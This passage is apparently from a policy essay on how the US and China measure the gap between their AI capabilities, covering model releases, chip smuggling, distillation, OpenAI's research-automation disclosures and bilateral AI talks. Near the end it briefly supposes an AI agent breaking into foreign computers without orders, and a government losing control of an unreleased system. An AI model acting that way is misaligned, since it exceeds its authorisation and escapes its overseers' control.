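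Secrecy explains little of this surprise. DeepSeek had published V3, the model it built R1 on, in December 2024, and by Epoch's estimate most of the computing power used for R1 went into V3. Anyone who had studied V3 could have seen that a Chinese laboratory was close behind. On Epoch's index, the largest Chinese lag since 2023 was 14 months, so the five-year estimate was probably wrong long before R1 appeared. But observers could not easily have known how quickly DeepSeek would reproduce OpenAI's new approach.

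President Trump called DeepSeek's release a wake-up call for American industry, Italy's data protection authority blocked the app, and Australia banned it from government devices. Washington also responded by improving its ability to measure Chinese AI, much as it had used satellites to improve its count of Soviet missiles. In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and CAISI's first such evaluation found DeepSeek behind the best American models.

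Moonshot's Kimi K3 came as another surprise despite better measurement of Chinese models. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers and AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. About a week before Kimi K3 appeared, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", as The Decoder reported. CAISI's tests of the previous Chinese model could not show what Moonshot was about to release.

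### Unreleased models and uncounted chips

All these estimates leave out models that developers have finished but not released. A commenter in the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* points out that Anthropic was already using its Mythos model internally in February 2026, while Moonshot probably released Kimi K2.6 within weeks of finishing it. Suppose American laboratories wait four months to release a finished model and Chinese laboratories wait two weeks. If a Chinese company releases an equally good model four months after the American release, the American model was finished seven and a half months before the Chinese one.

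Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also operates models that are not public, so the real gap may be smaller than it looks. An outsider who sees only releases therefore cannot tell whether the public estimate is too low or too high.

Chip stocks are just as hard to count. Axios reports that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through large smuggling networks. They also rent chips abroad, sometimes through intermediaries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on Alibaba's behalf. Epoch lacked the data to compare the total computing budgets of American and Chinese laboratories, so it used estimates for individual training runs instead.

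A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for some of this overseas computing. Licence applications could show Washington more clearly who uses the chips, but companies that expect a refusal have a reason to hide behind more intermediaries.

Patient outsiders can still learn a lot. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found in them increasingly sophisticated ways of training on the output of American models. American companies can also learn by monitoring their own customers. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract the abilities of its Claude models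 in more than 16 million exchanges.

Reporters can also learn about delays from anonymous sources. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. One said that new safeguards against distillation had helped delay it and that the rule on overseas computing could push it into 2027. Moonshot reportedly expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. But that same week Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three to four times its size. A late flagship is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory has stopped improving.

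### What OpenAI disclosed about its own research

AI that speeds up AI research could change the gap between rival states faster than any chip purchase, and outsiders can see very little of it. In September 2026, OpenAI volunteered that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

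OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing code that serves models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

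A rival could learn from this that the success rate had doubled in seven months, that some kinds of work were much further along than others, and that OpenAI was willing to devote a lot of computing power to its own staff. The rival could copy that approach.

A rival could not work out how much faster OpenAI's research was going. If every task were of this kind and took equal time, and people did only what the agents could not, research would go 85 percent faster. If such tasks made up a third of the work, the speedup would be about 18 percent. Both figures exclude the time people spend checking the agents' work and waiting for experiments. A rival also could not check how researchers chose the tasks or judged success. An outside evaluator with internal access, such as METR, could confirm those details, and confidential verification might one day let a rival government do so itself.

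The target date may be the most sensitive part of the disclosure, because Bas and Coe's later model ties preventive war to a rival's estimated completion date. A Chinese official who believes OpenAI's March 2028 target can plan around that date, whether or not OpenAI meets it.

Experience suggests that such an official should not dismiss the date as hype. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records of prediction, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, and predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

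Forecasts for a single year have sometimes been better. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for 2025 was 40 percent on FrontierMath, against an actual score of 40.7, but was 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark. These forecasters were predicting how public models would score on public tests, and a government has much less information when predicting the capabilities of a rival's unreleased systems.

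### Companies and governments have different motives

Developers have strong financial reasons to look capable. According to CAISI, Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by July. After the success of Kimi K3, Moonshot told investors that it planned to list in Hong Kong within six months. DeepSeek described V4 Pro more favourably than CAISI did on the basis of its private tests, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

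American companies also want to influence policy. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". That argument is more persuasive if China seems close. But the companies' valuations depend on their technological lead, so they also gain if investors believe that Chinese progress is copied from American models. Anthropic's accusation of distillation could benefit the company in this way even if it is accurate.

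Companies conceal information for commercial and legal reasons. An American laboratory can keep its strongest model from most customers so that rivals cannot train on its answers. Chinese laboratories have reason to hide smuggled chips and distillation, because either may bring new restrictions. Zhipu's Tang Jie said, against his company's interest in impressing investors, that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. He may have been candid, though the remark would also support a request for government help with chips.

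Governments send mixed messages because they speak to several audiences. In January 2026, Trump claimed that the United States led China "by a lot", but experts measured the lead in months (Tuquero, 2026, *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*). Witnesses who want Congress to act tend to describe a tighter contest. At one hearing, according to AEI, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator said "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher". A Chinese analyst could therefore find American statements to support almost any view of the gap.

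Beijing gains prestige when a state newspaper announces the smallest gap on record, but appearing that close may also provoke the United States. Kimi K3's release brought fresh threats from the Trump administration, according to DW, and the rule on overseas computing followed four months later. The timing doesn't prove that the release caused the rule. Still, a government would be wise to publish fewer good results if it expects them to lead to export controls, theft or sabotage. Mueller's advice not to oversell AI to an insecure rival also applies to China.

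### How officials read each other's claims

There is little evidence about what officials privately believe. CAISI checks Chinese developers' claims instead of simply accepting them, and prints Z.ai's claims beside its own results. Its most informative tests are private. Keeping a test secret makes its results more reliable for the government that runs it, but harder for the other government to accept, since it cannot rerun the test. Chinese officials may also distrust CAISI because its stated role includes advancing American leadership in AI.

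Testing models reveals little about what a government wants to do with them. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, research and public services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If he is right, American officials who believe Beijing shares OpenAI's goals may wrongly treat every strong Chinese model as a step in a race to build it.

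The best evidence from the Chinese side is still the AlphaGo research mentioned earlier. If Chinese military researchers read OpenAI's report as they read AlphaGo, they would mistake a company's research target for a national one. But that research covers military researchers' views of a system from the 2010s, so it may not reflect what China's leaders think now. Historians could check American beliefs about the Soviet bomb only after the archives opened, and the equivalent records for AI may stay closed for decades.

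### The talks of September and November 2026

The two governments have begun to talk about AI directly. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

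US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

In these public accounts, neither country has promised to tell the other how capable its best models are, how many chips it has or when it expects to reach a particular level of capability. They could use the dialogue to discuss these things. The promise of human control concerns how a state uses AI, and a rival could not easily check it because the same weapon may work with or without a person's approval.

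The incident channel is the most concrete step. It could make either side less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, for example if an AI agent broke into foreign computers without orders. It would do less to prevent accidents or to settle how far apart the two countries are in AI capability.

Using the channel could also give away secrets. A government that reported losing control of an unreleased system would reveal that the system existed, and perhaps what it could do. The state with the most advanced hidden project would have the strongest reason not to report. The two governments could reduce this problem by first agreeing to report only incidents whose effects had already reached the other country, since the other side would probably be investigating those anyway.
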